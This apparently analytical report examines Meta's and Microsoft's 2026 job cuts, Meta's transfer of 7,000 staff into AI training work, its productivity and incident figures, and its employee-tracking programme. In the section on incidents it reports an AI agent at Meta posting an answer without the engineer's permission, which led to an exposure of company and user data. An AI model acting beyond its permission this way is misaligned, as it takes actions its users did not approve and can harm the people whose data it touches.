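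So if Meta needed to "offset" something, it could have been Reality Labs' losses as reasonably as data centre spending. But those losses were not new, and Meta had increased its total workforce in 2024 and 2025 despite them. The capex forecast was what had changed by 2026. Meta had also not hidden the metaverse's failure, since it said in January that it was moving money away from it.

### Microsoft's choice of long-serving staff

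Microsoft based eligibility for its buyouts on age and years of service, not on how much of a person's work AI could do. If anything, the offer went to the employees who seemed less likely to be losing work to AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had found in 2025 that employment was falling among young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, while it was stable or growing for most experienced ones.

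This is a good argument against the idea that AI had taken over the work of the particular people who left, but a weaker one against the idea that Microsoft needed fewer people because of AI. A company can have one reason for how many jobs it cuts and another for whose jobs it cuts. Domenique Camacho Moran, the employment lawyer, gave a plausible reason for seeking volunteers, which is that they are less likely to sue.

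But the replacement explanation works only if Microsoft moves people between jobs. Suppose AI does enough of the accounts department's work to make two accountants unnecessary, and two veteran programmers take the buyout. Microsoft then has two accountants too many and two programmers too few. It can solve this only if the accountants can learn to program or AI can also cover for the programmers. Nobody had reported anything like this by the end of May.

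### The case that AI reduced the need for staff

Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, most directly defended the link between AI and the cuts. In an investor note quoted by SiliconANGLE, he wrote that Meta was using AI to "automate tasks that once required large teams", which let it cut costs and stay productive. He described a strategy but did not measure its results. Index.vn quotes Anthony Tuggle, a leadership expert, as calling the cuts a "fundamental structural change", and puts the two companies' planned cuts at more than 20,000 jobs. The total is that high only if it includes Meta's 6,000 unfilled roles and all 8,750 Microsoft employees eligible for voluntary buyouts.

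The better evidence came from the companies' own figures on programming. Nadella said in 2025 that AI was writing up to 30% of Microsoft's code, and Li reported in January that output per engineer at Meta was up 30% in about a year. Neither figure means that the company needs 30% fewer programmers. If a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI writes 30% of that code, the programmer saves at most 12% of the week, and checking the AI's code uses up some of that time.

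Even so, gains of this size could have been enough for a 10% cut. To do the same work with 10% fewer people, a team has to raise its output per person by about 11%:

1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11

Meta's engineers had done nearly three times better than that, if we accept Li's measure of output. Riemer and Peter make a similar comparison with Google, where chief executive Sundar Pichai claimed a 10% increase in engineering speed. They say this "could tally" with cuts of 7% to 10% at most of the companies they mention. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 7% at Microsoft is the share of US staff who were offered a buyout, and Pichai was talking about Google's engineers.

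The larger gap in this argument is that Meta was cutting jobs throughout the company. A 30% gain among engineers does not reduce the work of recruiters or lawyers, and Meta had published no comparable figure for them. Li also did not accept that more productive engineers meant fewer engineers. The defenders had shown that AI could have made some of the layoffs possible, but they had not shown that Meta's managers decided on the cuts for that reason.

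### Gains achieved and gains expected

A company can also lay people off before AI is able to do their work. Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Investor's Business Daily that many organisations were "rushing to reduce headcount before they're actually seeing the gains" from AI.

A hypothetical support team has ten people who each answer 100 questions a week. With a good AI tool, each could answer 125, so eight people could handle all 1,000. If the manager waits until everyone is answering 125 before dismissing two people, she is cutting for gains already achieved, and customers notice nothing. If she dismisses them as soon as she buys the tool, she is cutting for expected gains. The other eight can answer only 800 questions a week at first, so 200 go unanswered until the team learns to use the tool. If the tool never works as well as she hoped, she has to hire again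 or accept worse service.

Riemer and Peter think something like the second case is the most likely explanation for the tech layoffs. In their view, executives believe that AI will change how people build software but do not know how, so they cut staff, expect the same output and leave the remaining teams to work out how AI can help. The layoffs are then partly a way to make people use AI. This also explains why executives might be vague about which tasks AI would take over, since they would not know yet.

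The evidence available in May pointed more to gains expected from AI than to gains already achieved. Li had given investors no figure for how much of the cut was due to AI, and Zuckerberg told employees that he had no "crystal ball plan" for the next three years. If managers had measured how many employees AI had made unnecessary, they could have been more precise, although they might also have withheld the number.

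Brent Schutte, chief investment officer at Northwestern Mutual Wealth Management, described a milder form of the same behaviour. He thought companies were hiring more cautiously because AI might make their current workers more productive, but had not yet begun laying people off "en masse". His account fits Meta's decision to close 6,000 open roles better than its decision to dismiss 8,000 people. A company can fill an empty role later if AI does not make its workers more productive, but it may not be able to rehire an experienced engineer it has dismissed.

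The explanations predict different things before and after a cut:

| Reason for the cut | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains already achieved | Output per person has risen and staff have time to spare | The remaining staff keep up from the start |
| AI gains expected | Output per person has not risen enough | Work piles up until the tools improve or the company hires again |
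| Money for AI spending | Staff may be fully occupied | The company drops or delays some work and keeps spending on AI |
| Earlier over-hiring | Some staff have too little to do, even without AI | The remaining staff keep up without new tools |

A smooth quarter after the layoffs would fit both explanations, that AI had already made employees more productive and that the company had earlier hired too many people. Telling them apart would require knowing whether employees had spare time before they began using AI. Outages, overtime and missed deadlines would be evidence against both, but they could also result from the disruption and low morale that follow any big layoff. A few bad weeks would therefore be weaker evidence than a staff shortage lasting many months.

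### How AI can cost a job without doing it

Spending on AI can cause job cuts even when AI automates nothing. To buy more servers and still protect its profit, Meta might cut a recruiter whose work no AI system can do, and then recruit fewer people. If Meta had spent less on AI, she would still be employed there.

This is what Zuckerberg described on 30 April, and it explains how he could deny that AI efficiency was behind the layoffs and still blame AI for them. Many sceptics and defenders were also arguing past each other, because "AI did not take these jobs" and "these people lost their jobs because of AI" can both be true.

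Directions on Microsoft (2026), which specialises in analysing the company, gave the same explanation for Microsoft's cost cutting, writing that the company was looking for savings "to pump money back into datacenter spending". This was an inference, since Hood had not said it about the buyout. Mahaney likewise expected Meta to reinvest its savings.

One objection is that neither company was short of money. The Next Web notes that Meta had earned more than $22 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and was "choosing to spend the money on machines." The savings were also small compared with capital spending. Both points count against the claim that Meta had to cut jobs to build data centres. But Meta may still have cut jobs to limit the effect of AI spending on its profit, which savings of a few billion dollars could do.

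Executives who wanted a smaller company anyway could still have used AI spending as a pretext, because it sounded better than admitting they had over-hired. But the spending was real, and Meta's capital expenditures came to $19.8 billion in the first quarter. In May, no outsider could tell whether Meta would have made the same cuts if that figure had been half as large.

The funding and replacement explanations also overlap more than the recruiter's case suggests. Li told investors that Meta needed computing power partly because its own employees were starting to manage AI agents. Some of the money saved on salaries could therefore pay for computers that help the remaining staff do more. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, described companies competing to do more with fewer people, thereby "freeing up money to spend on expensive chips." If they succeed,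 AI may later do jobs that companies first cut to pay for it.

### Claims that later evidence could test

By the end of May, people on both sides had made claims that later events could support or contradict:

- **AI efficiency was not driving Meta's layoffs.** Internal planning documents could contradict Zuckerberg. So could a list of the jobs cut, if most were in teams that Meta had just reorganised around AI.
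- **Meta was planning more cuts for the second half of 2026.** Reuters had reported this, and executives would neither confirm it nor rule it out.
- **Companies were cutting before the gains arrived.** Gartner predicted that about half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire for those roles within a year. Meta and Microsoft could test the broader idea by refilling the jobs they had removed, or by leaving them empty without falling behind.
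- **The savings would go back into investment.** Meta's spending on pay and infrastructure over the following quarters could show whether Mahaney was right, although nobody could follow an individual dollar.
- **Microsoft's headcount would fall in fiscal 2027.** The company's employee count could test Hood's forecast, and its recruitment could show whether it was replacing expensive veterans with cheaper staff.
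- **AI would change the kind of people the companies need.** Riemer and Peter proposed to "watch what they hire". If the companies recruited people with different skills and became more capable, that would support the view that AI is useful. If they "simply pocket the payroll savings", Riemer and Peter wrote, "the cynics were right."

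## 20 May 2026: Meta's layoff day and the move of staff into AI work

Meta sent the layoff emails in three waves on Wednesday 20 May, each at 4 a.m. local time. Staff in Singapore got theirs first, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Begins 8,000 Global Job Cuts in Asian Hub of Singapore* (2026). It was then 1 p.m. on Tuesday in California, so staff at the Menlo Park headquarters could read about the first layoffs during their working day, 15 hours before their own wave.

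Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, had told employees to work from home on 20 May, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) predicted that the company's offices would be mostly empty. Two days earlier, she had announced that Meta would also reassign about 7,000 people to AI work.

### Where the jobs were

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies with at least 100 staff to file a notice with state labour departments before a mass layoff, as WARN Act Database explains. These notices are public records.

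LayoffTracker lists Meta's notices for California, Washington State and New York City. The three New York City notices cover 417 people on West 33rd Street, 389 on Broadway and 354 on 10th Avenue. The Irish figure comes from RTÉ's *Around 350 Irish-based jobs under threat at Meta*, and the last row is the rest of the 8,000.

| Place | Jobs | Share of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 3,196 | 40% |
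| Washington State | 1,395 | 17% |
| New York City | 1,160 | 15% |
| Los Angeles | 74 | 1% |
| Ireland | about 350 | 4% |
| Everywhere else | about 1,800 | 23% |

Menlo Park accounts for 2,212 of the Bay Area job cuts. Miami Herald's *Meta to slash thousands more Bay Area jobs* (2026) gives a higher Bay Area total of 3,715, but that includes 519 jobs Meta cut there earlier in the year.

These counts cover people who received notice, some of whom may have stayed. Gale wrote in the California notices that anyone who accepted another position at Meta before their leaving date would stay. In Ireland, the emails described recipients only as "potentially impacted", according to RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses*. Eurofound's *Meta, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) puts the expected Irish workforce after the cuts at just under 1,500.

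Washington State lost about 20% of its Meta jobs, twice the global rate and about the same as Ireland. Half of the lost jobs were at one office in Bellevue. According to *Meta lays off nearly 1,400 Seattle area employees*, by Halverson and Boyanton, Meta expanded quickly in the Seattle area during the pandemic, when it was concentrating its virtual-reality work there, and at one point had 8,800 local employees. It had about 7,000 just before the May cuts. Some of the Seattle layoffs could therefore be a late correction of pandemic hiring. But GeekWire found in the state filing that this round also included people working on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, advertising and infrastructure, and none of those businesses was shrinking.

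Engineers and product managers lost the most jobs in the Seattle area. This is weak evidence for the replacement explanation, because a big engineering office will lose a lot of engineers in almost any layoff. The rate is more informative, and Gergely puts it at about 10% of Meta's engineers, the same as for the company as a whole. Meta had claimed large gains from AI in programming, but if AI had made engineers in particular unnecessary, we would expect Meta to have dismissed them at a higher rate than recruiters or lawyers.

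### Zuckerberg's note

In a message to employees the same day, Zuckerberg said it was "always sad to say goodbye" to people who had contributed to Meta and that he felt "the weight of that". He called AI "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes" and said Meta was in a good position but could not be sure of success.

The most important news for the remaining employees was that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". This reflected a real change, because he had called off planning for the November wave the night before, though the company had not officially told employees about that wave.

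The statement was also carefully limited. The American Bazaar reports the objection that "company-wide" left Meta free to make cuts in particular divisions, such as Reality Labs. Meta had already done this twice in 2026, in January and March. The statement covered only the remaining seven months of the year, and it gave an expectation rather than a promise. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would not always get the balance between change and stability right.

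He also defended the new structure, writing that people liked having more ownership of their work and "less bureaucracy and management to navigate". Three weeks earlier he had told employees that the layoffs had nothing to do with the reorganisation into "AI native" teams, which is hard to reconcile with Gale's memo about the transfers. The American Bazaar quotes her as writing that many of the heads of Meta's organisations "incorporated AI native design principles to their new org structures" as they worked on the changes. According to HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*, the plan also eliminated managerial roles across the company.

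Zuckerberg's statement could still be partly true. The budget may have determined how many people Meta laid off, while the reorganisation helped determine which ones. But the reorganisation was evidently a direct cause of some managers' layoffs, since pods have no formal managers.

### 7,000 people and four groups

Gale announced the transfers on Monday 18 May. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026) names the four groups that the 7,000 would join: Applied AI Engineering, Agent Transformation Accelerator XFN (short for "cross-functional"), Central Analytics and Enterprise Solutions. The first two belonged to a programme called "AI for Work". Central Analytics would track the productivity and performance of Meta's internal AI agents, a technology that some employees thought might replace them.

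Applied AI was the largest of the groups. Meta had already formed it in March to support the researchers at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and by June it had about 6,500 engineers and product managers, according to WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026). Its head, Maher Saba, had been at Meta for 12 years and was previously a vice president in Reality Labs.

Adding the 7,000 and the 6,500 would be a mistake, because most of the people are probably in both. The 7,000 were moving into four groups, and the 6,500 were everybody in one of those groups, Applied AI, a few weeks later. But if all 6,500 had arrived as part of the 7,000, only 500 would have been left for the other three groups. Applied AI must also have had some staff since March. Gergely Orosz recalls in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026) that he was already writing before the layoffs that Meta was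 forcing engineers into data labelling. We don't know whether Gale's 7,000 included those earlier moves.

Orosz writes that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work. The 7,000 people Meta moved were only 9% of its 77,986 employees, but the share was higher among engineers because Meta took mostly engineers and product managers. It took few or no lawyers, recruiters or sales staff.

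If all 6,500 members of Applied AI came from one pool of engineers and product managers, we can work out how big that pool would have to be:

6,500 ÷ 0.30 = about 21,700

6,500 ÷ 0.20 = 32,500

That is between 28% and 42% of the company, a believable share for a business built on software, so the figures can all be right. The 20% to 30% figure is still the least reliable, because it comes from a newsletter writer with contacts among Meta's engineers rather than from the company, and it may not apply to every team.

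Layoffs and transfers together could shrink a team far more than layoffs alone. Suppose an infrastructure team has 20 engineers. If Meta lays off two and moves four to six to Applied AI, 12 to 14 remain. The team has shrunk by 30% to 40%, although only 10% of its members have lost their jobs at Meta. Orosz reports that some teams shrank by this much. Meta's planning scenarios included cuts of 60%, also counting redeployment, so the May changes took some teams more than halfway there.

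### Making problems for a machine to solve

Much of the work in Applied AI was data labelling. In its simplest form, a person attaches the correct answer or a judgement of quality to an example, such as a photograph or a piece of code, and an AI model learns from thousands of these labelled examples. Some of Meta's engineers did a more elaborate version. One employee told WIRED about generating puzzles to test how reliably models from Meta and other companies could solve them.

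In programming, for example, an engineer might remember a bug that once made a messaging app send the same message twice. She would prepare a small program with that bug, write instructions for fixing it, and add automatic checks that the model cannot see. These would test whether the message now arrives once and whether the fix has broken anything else. She would then let a model try the problem ten times.

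If the model succeeds all ten times, the problem is too easy to teach it much. If it always fails, the problem may be too hard, or her instructions may be unclear, and she has to find out which. A problem it solves three times out of ten is more useful. During training, the software rewards the three successful attempts and adjusts the model to make similar solutions more likely.

The same problem can serve as a test, but only if Meta keeps it out of the training data. Otherwise a good result might show only that the model remembers the answer. Repeated attempts matter here as well. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time sounds competent, but an AI agent may have to get five such steps right in a row to finish a task:

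0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

It would finish only about a third of its tasks. This is one reason to test how reliably a model solves a puzzle instead of whether it can solve it at all.

Automatic checks can't judge everything. Two code fixes may both work, although one is so tangled that no colleague could maintain it. In the grading part of the job, an engineer compares them and marks the better one, and the model learns from that preference. Grading takes experience, but an engineer who does it all week builds nothing that users will see.

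### Why not hire contractors?

AI companies often buy this kind of work from outside firms such as Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In 2025 Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's superintelligence lab.

Meta used its own staff because it believed that its average employee had "significantly higher" intelligence than outside contractors, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's months-old AI unit is a soul-crushing gulag*. Zuckerberg argued similarly at an internal meeting when defending the separate programme that recorded employees' clicks and keystrokes. "AI models learn by watching really smart people do things," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

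This reasoning has some merit. By 2026 AI models could already solve most ordinary programming exercises, so new training problems had to be difficult. Somebody who has never run a large system will struggle to invent a realistic failure in one. Meta's engineers also knew its private code, which the company might not want to show an outside firm that works for competitors.

Meta was also in a hurry. *Meta turns its engineers into trainers in coding race* (Li, 2026) describes an "unusually aggressive internal training campaign" meant to help Meta catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Meta could reassign its own engineers in a week, faster than it could recruit thousands of specialist contractors, and the engineers' salaries were already in the budget.

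At the $400,000 per job assumed in the earlier estimate of savings, the 6,500 people in Applied AI cost Meta $2.6 billion a year, about four-fifths of the $3.2 billion it saves by laying off 8,000 people. Meta also gave up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built or repaired. Orosz spoke to teams whose key engineers had gone to AI labelling and taken with them critical knowledge that nobody else had.

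The argument from intelligence also leaves out motivation. A brilliant engineer who resents the task may write worse problems than a competent contractor who chose it and is paid for quality. Meta was relying on its staff to put real effort into work that many had not asked for.

### "More rewarding" or a draft

Gale said the new groups would be flatter, with smaller teams. In the memo seen by Bloomberg, she predicted that the transfers would make Meta "more productive" and the work "more rewarding". Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told GeekWire that the company was moving thousands of employees to "business critical priorities".

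From Meta's side, moving staff into AI work was reasonable. The company was behind its rivals in the technology it considered most important, and it had thousands of capable programmers working on products that were already successful. A company is generally entitled to change what its employees work on. Some of the 7,000 might otherwise have been laid off, and they kept their salaries and worked in the part of Meta that was getting the most money.

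The employees' complaint was mainly that they had no choice. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes them as elite engineers "drafted to label data". Three members of the unit told WIRED that unhappiness was widespread over how Meta had assembled it and the drudgery of the work. "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden," one of them said, adding that they barely spoke to anyone and just received tasks every week. The same person compared the unit to the gulag, a wild exaggeration for a highly paid office job, but the complaint about isolation is specific and fits a unit that planned one manager for every 50 people.

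Three anonymous employees can't show how most of the 6,500 people in the unit felt, and people who are content with a transfer rarely contact reporters. Orosz's account makes the complaint more believable because it explains what the engineers had lost. He writes that for most of Meta's history, its engineers had been free to do good work and had built their careers around their individual "impact". An engineer who made Instagram load faster could point to the result, but it is much harder to take credit for one puzzle among many thousands.

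Some also believed they were helping to automate their own jobs, a fear that the Project OT documents later showed to be reasonable. Gale promised more rewarding work but did not address this fear. If an engineer's puzzles made the model a better programmer, Meta might later need fewer engineers, and she could lose her job.

### What 15,000 changed jobs say about replacement

Together the layoffs and transfers affected about 15,000 people:

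8,000 + 7,000 = 15,000

15,000 ÷ 77,986 = 19%

News reports rounded this to 20%. For example, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes an overhaul that would affect about a fifth of employees. This figure is easy to confuse with the 20% or more that Reuters reported in March, which counted only layoffs.

Meta still wanted the labour of the 7,000 because its AI was not yet good enough. It needed people to invent problems for the models, check answers and decide which of two solutions was better, so "replaced by AI" is the wrong description of what happened to these staff.

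The transfers also make it harder to argue that AI was already doing the work of the 8,000 who left. Meta dismissed engineers and product managers in the same week that it moved thousands of others into Applied AI, a unit that needed them. If AI had left it with too many programmers, it could have transferred more of them and dismissed fewer. Meta may have thought some were unsuitable, and many of the 8,000 had other occupations. But the funding explanation, applied to staff instead of servers, accounts for both the layoffs and the transfers more easily. Meta wanted a large new AI workforce and limited its total wage bill by cutting other jobs.

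However, Meta's existing teams lost all 15,000 people, so those who stayed would each have to produce about 24% more to keep total output the same. The layoffs alone would have required an increase of only 11%. Executives may have accepted the larger gap because they trusted AI tools to fill it. Susan Li's figure of a 30% rise in output per engineer would just about be enough, if it measured finished work and applied to everyone.

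It would not be enough for the teams that lost the most. The team of 20 that now has 12 to 14 engineers needs each of them to produce 43% to 67% more. Orosz reports that teams with cuts of this size struggled to cope with their workloads. We would expect this if Meta had acted on gains that it hoped AI would bring, or if it had decided that catching up in AI was worth some neglect of everything else.

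## June to September 2026: what happened inside Meta after the layoffs

In June 2026 Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that code changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year. Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. Reuters published both figures in August. It also reported, from other internal posts, that major technical and security incidents were up 40% on the previous year, and the time staff spent dealing with them was up 70%. Meta declined to comment on the internal data, according to The Next Web.

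| | Change in a year | Level now, if a year earlier = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 320 |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% | 136 |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 140 |
| Staff time spent on those incidents | +70% | 170 |

The four figures may not cover exactly the same twelve months, so the comparisons between them are rough.

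### Much more code, somewhat more product

The 220% figure is based on the number of changes, regardless of their size or value. An engineer who used to submit one large change may now submit five small ones with an AI agent's help. The 220% and 36% figures also cover different kinds of work. Much of the code in internal platforms is for testing software or running data centres, and Meta never meant it to become a feature. The two figures therefore don't show what share of changes reached users. Some of the internal work may also have made the apps faster or cheaper to run without adding features.

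Even when engineers are building something for users, writing the code is only part of the job. Suppose a feature takes ten weeks, of which the team spends four writing code and six on design, review and testing. AI then makes the writing 3.2 times as fast and changes nothing else:

(4 ÷ 3.2) + 6 = 7.25 weeks

10 ÷ 7.25 = 1.38

The team can ship 38% more features in a year. The four weeks are an assumption, so the closeness to Meta's 36% is a coincidence, but a large gain in one step can easily become a modest gain in what reaches users. The programmers may also spend the weeks they save on experiments and internal tools, which raises the number of code changes further.

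Meta's staff had another reason to produce more code than they needed. The company measured their AI use in performance reviews and had told them that one in ten would lose their jobs. Orosz argues that everybody then overused AI to improve their own statistics. An engineer who wants to look busy can ask an agent to rewrite code that already works. Nobody has estimated how much of the 220% came about this way.

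The 36% is still a substantial gain. If AI caused all of it, a team could lose about 26% of its people and ship as many features as before:

1 − (1 ÷ 1.36) = 0.26

That would more than cover a 10% layoff, but it is far short of the 150% rise in output per person that a team would need to make up for losing 60% of its staff, the most drastic scenario in the Project OT plan. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against the plan than against the idea that AI was useful. But a feature count treats a small new button the same as a major redesign, and most of the year Bosworth described came before the layoffs, when the teams still had nearly all their people.

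### Why the incidents have no single cause

Staff time on major incidents grew faster than the number of incidents, so the average incident took about 21% more staff time (170 ÷ 140 = 1.21). Repairs may have slowed, engineers may have called in more colleagues, or a few very bad failures may have raised the average.

AI looks better when incidents are compared with the number of code changes. Incidents rose by 40% while changes more than tripled, so there were fewer than half as many major incidents per change as a year earlier. But a lower rate does not shorten an outage for the people it affects, and many trivial changes would lower the rate without making the risky ones any safer. The number of incidents per new feature hardly changed.

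By June, Meta had let AI write much more of its code, dismissed about a tenth of its engineers and moved thousands of others into AI training work. TechSpot reports that layoffs and transfers had shrunk some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May. These changes could combine to cause an outage, and there would be no sensible way to assign each a percentage of the blame. For example, an AI agent might make a mistake in the code that stores photographs when the engineer who would have spotted it has moved to another unit and the colleague on call joined the team only a week ago. If the service went down for six hours, a more careful agent, the old reviewer or a more experienced person on call might each have shortened or prevented the outage.

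AI was already causing problems at Meta before the layoffs. Infrastructure teams had warned about AI-generated code in March and about badly supervised agents in April. Ammon News, citing The Information, describes another incident from before the layoffs, in which an engineer asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted a bad answer without the engineer's permission. The colleague acted on it and exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorised engineers for two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The May layoffs can't have caused any of this, but AI wasn't the only thing changing at Meta even when the infrastructure teams gave their warnings, because the company had begun building its Applied AI unit in March.

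Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, puts more of the blame on management. He says the layoffs and transfers led to low morale and a series of embarrassing outages. He also found that the integrity teams, which deal with abuse of Meta's apps, were already stretched before they lost anybody. In 2022, his newsletter had described Meta's engineers as moving fast with stable infrastructure, and he thinks the company threw that away.

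Meta could investigate the question better than any outsider because it could compare teams that lost many engineers but used little AI with teams that used a lot of AI and kept their people. The totals Reuters published combine both kinds of team.

The best-known failure of the summer happened in June, when attackers exploited a weakness in Meta's new AI customer support tool to take over some high-profile Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. Meta had evidently let the tool affect accounts without enough protection. It is unclear whether a fully staffed team would have caught the flaw before launch.

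### Recording employees to train agents

In April, Meta introduced the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded how US employees used their computers. According to workers quoted in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, the software collected mouse movements, click locations, keystrokes and screen content. Meta wanted to use the recordings to teach AI agents to operate a computer as a person does.

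An employee moving a meeting to Thursday might open her calendar, click on the meeting, change the date and save it. The recording pairs each screen with what she did next, and a model trained on many such pairs learns to predict the next action from the screen. Later, a user can ask the model to move a meeting and it will produce the clicks itself. The software has to record the screen because clicks alone are useless for this training, and the screen may show a private message or a colleague's performance review.

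Employees objected to the privacy and security risks, and many believed they were training their own replacements. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 20 May that more than 1,000 had signed a petition against the programme. Mack Ward, a software engineer, wrote in a post to colleagues, "AI is a freight train, but the future is not a foregone conclusion." By the start of July, the petition had more than 1,600 signatures, according to The Straits Times, and some employees were comparing the company to a "data extraction factory". The signatories were only about 2% of the workforce, but people may hesitate to sign a petition against their employer during layoffs.

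Meta paused the programme on 22 June, after about two months, citing data security rather than the petition. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters that sensitive data from the programme, including private conversations and performance data, had been accessible to everyone who worked at Meta. A spokesperson said Meta had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data. The company would not say how long the pause would last.

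The software ran only on American machines, but it also captured exchanges with colleagues in Europe, where privacy law is stricter, and so risked attracting European regulators' attention. This gave Meta a legal reason to stop. It also embarrassed the company by confirming one of the petitioners' main fears.

The programme also came up in a lawsuit. On 14 July, 26 employees selected for dismissal sued Meta in a federal court in California, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). They allege that Meta used a group of internal AI systems, including keystroke and activity monitoring, to choose people for the May layoffs, and that the selections targeted workers with disabilities and those who had taken medical or family leave.

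These are allegations, and Meta has said that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions, though it did not mention layoffs in that statement. The recording programme may have supplied some of the data, but it had been running for only a few weeks when Meta made its list. A system that measures activity could plausibly disadvantage people on leave, because they produce no keystrokes. Even if the employees prove their case, they will have shown that AI helped choose who left, not that it could do those people's work.

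### What the leaders admitted

Favourable sentiment in Meta's half-yearly staff survey, Pulse, fell from 74% to 55%. The results don't show how much of the fall was due to the layoffs, the transfers or the tracking. If employees answered after 20 May, most of those who had lost their jobs were probably not included, so the fall among everyone affected may have been larger.

Bosworth acknowledged that morale was probably at its lowest since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to *Chez Meta, la société de Mark Zuckerberg, le moral est si bas*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. In that scandal, which broke in 2018, a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

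In a memo about the reorganisation on 12 June, Zuckerberg admitted for the first time that Meta had "made mistakes and will almost certainly make more" (Small, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta ‘Made Mistakes’*). He repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. According to KSL's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*, he also said that Meta would try to find new roles for staff and planned to spend more on team trips. Executives later let some engineers in the AI training unit return to their former teams and improved office perks.

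Meta did benefit from the transfers. The company told Reuters that data from the Applied AI unit had helped train a model it released in July. Gergely Orosz, otherwise a severe critic, credits Meta for its new AI model, Muse Spark, which placed seventh in the world in one August ranking, ahead of Google's. According to Orosz, Meta did all the damage to its engineering teams in order to restart its work on AI coding models and release Muse Spark.

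Zuckerberg's second admission, at a staff meeting in July, mattered more for the argument about replacement. He said that the development of AI agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", though he still expected benefits within three to six months. That period had begun by March, when Meta's senior leaders were already planning cuts. He was therefore conceding that a forecast behind the company's plans had been wrong, at least about the timing. This is stronger evidence than anything critics had produced that Meta had been planning around gains it did not yet have.

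Zuckerberg held to the idea in a 6,500-word essay later in the summer, predicting plenty of jobs in the economy as a whole but writing that "company sizes may shrink". Meanwhile, Meta ran advertisements saying it was betting on people. The two messages are compatible if people find work at a larger number of smaller companies, though that is little comfort to employees who want to stay at Meta. Bosworth was blunter with staff, telling them in August to stop citing the time AI had saved them as a reason to ask for time off.

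The three to six months in Zuckerberg's July forecast run from October 2026 to January 2027. The leading AI models had improved markedly by early December, which makes his forecast for the technology look better than it did in July. But Meta had struggled to turn a great deal of AI-written code into working products, and better models alone may not solve that problem.

### Why Zuckerberg called off the November wave

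On the night of 19 May, hours before the layoff emails went out, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped planning for a second restructuring in November. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, the Reuters investigation that revealed this, describes three pressures on him at the time: employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested AI agents were not delivering the productivity Meta had hoped for, and some investors were asking what the company's AI spending had achieved. Reuters could not establish which of these pressures, if any, led to his decision.

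The revolt fits the timing best. Employees had filled Meta's internal network with complaints, and some had confronted Bosworth directly. In the message he sent the next day, Zuckerberg told them what they most wanted to hear, that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, and said Meta needed to give people more stability. But he still laid off 8,000 people the next morning despite their anger, and Meta kept recording keystrokes for another month. If he was responding to the revolt, he gave up only the part of the plan he could still drop without much disruption.

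Disappointment with the agents is also a plausible reason for the reversal, because a second wave of cuts would have relied on them more heavily than the first. Bosworth didn't post his figures until June, so they can't have persuaded Zuckerberg by themselves, but executives may have seen earlier versions and certainly had the warnings from March and April. Three weeks before the reversal, Zuckerberg was still telling investors about dramatic productivity gains. If disappointment was the reason, he either lost confidence within those three weeks or was already less confident than he sounded.

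Investors' doubts are harder to connect with the decision. Meta's shares had fallen sharply after it raised its spending forecast on 29 April, but investors worried about costs would normally want more job cuts, not fewer. Their doubts could have been a reason for fewer cuts if they had stopped believing in the whole AI plan, including the savings it promised.

Orosz suggests that very large layoffs in the name of AI could have led governments to protect employees more strictly or to tax companies that replace staff with AI. He is surprised that Meta's leaders seem to have overlooked this possibility. He has no evidence that it influenced Zuckerberg.

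The reversal is hard to explain if Meta planned the November cuts only to pay for AI infrastructure. Its need for money did not shrink after May, since Politis reports that analysts expected its AI infrastructure spending to consume all the cash from its operations in 2026. Executives therefore had at least as much financial reason for the cuts in the summer as in the spring. The November cuts must also have depended on whether smaller teams could do the work, or on how much more the staff would tolerate.

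### Resignations, and money to stay

Meta had 75,472 employees at the end of June, about 2,500 fewer than three months earlier. The June total still included roughly 8,000 people who were leaving under the May layoffs, so the drop came from other departures, including smaller layoffs before May, and from jobs that Meta did not fill. The number of resignations is unknown, and most of the evidence about them comes from Orosz's conversations with engineers.

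In August he described a "resignation wave" among senior engineers. Long-serving staff told him that Meta had never before tried to outbid another employer when an engineer resigned. Now it was offering large one-off share grants to people who were leaving for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller AI companies. He spoke to seven senior engineers who had received these offers, which ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million, usually spread over three years.

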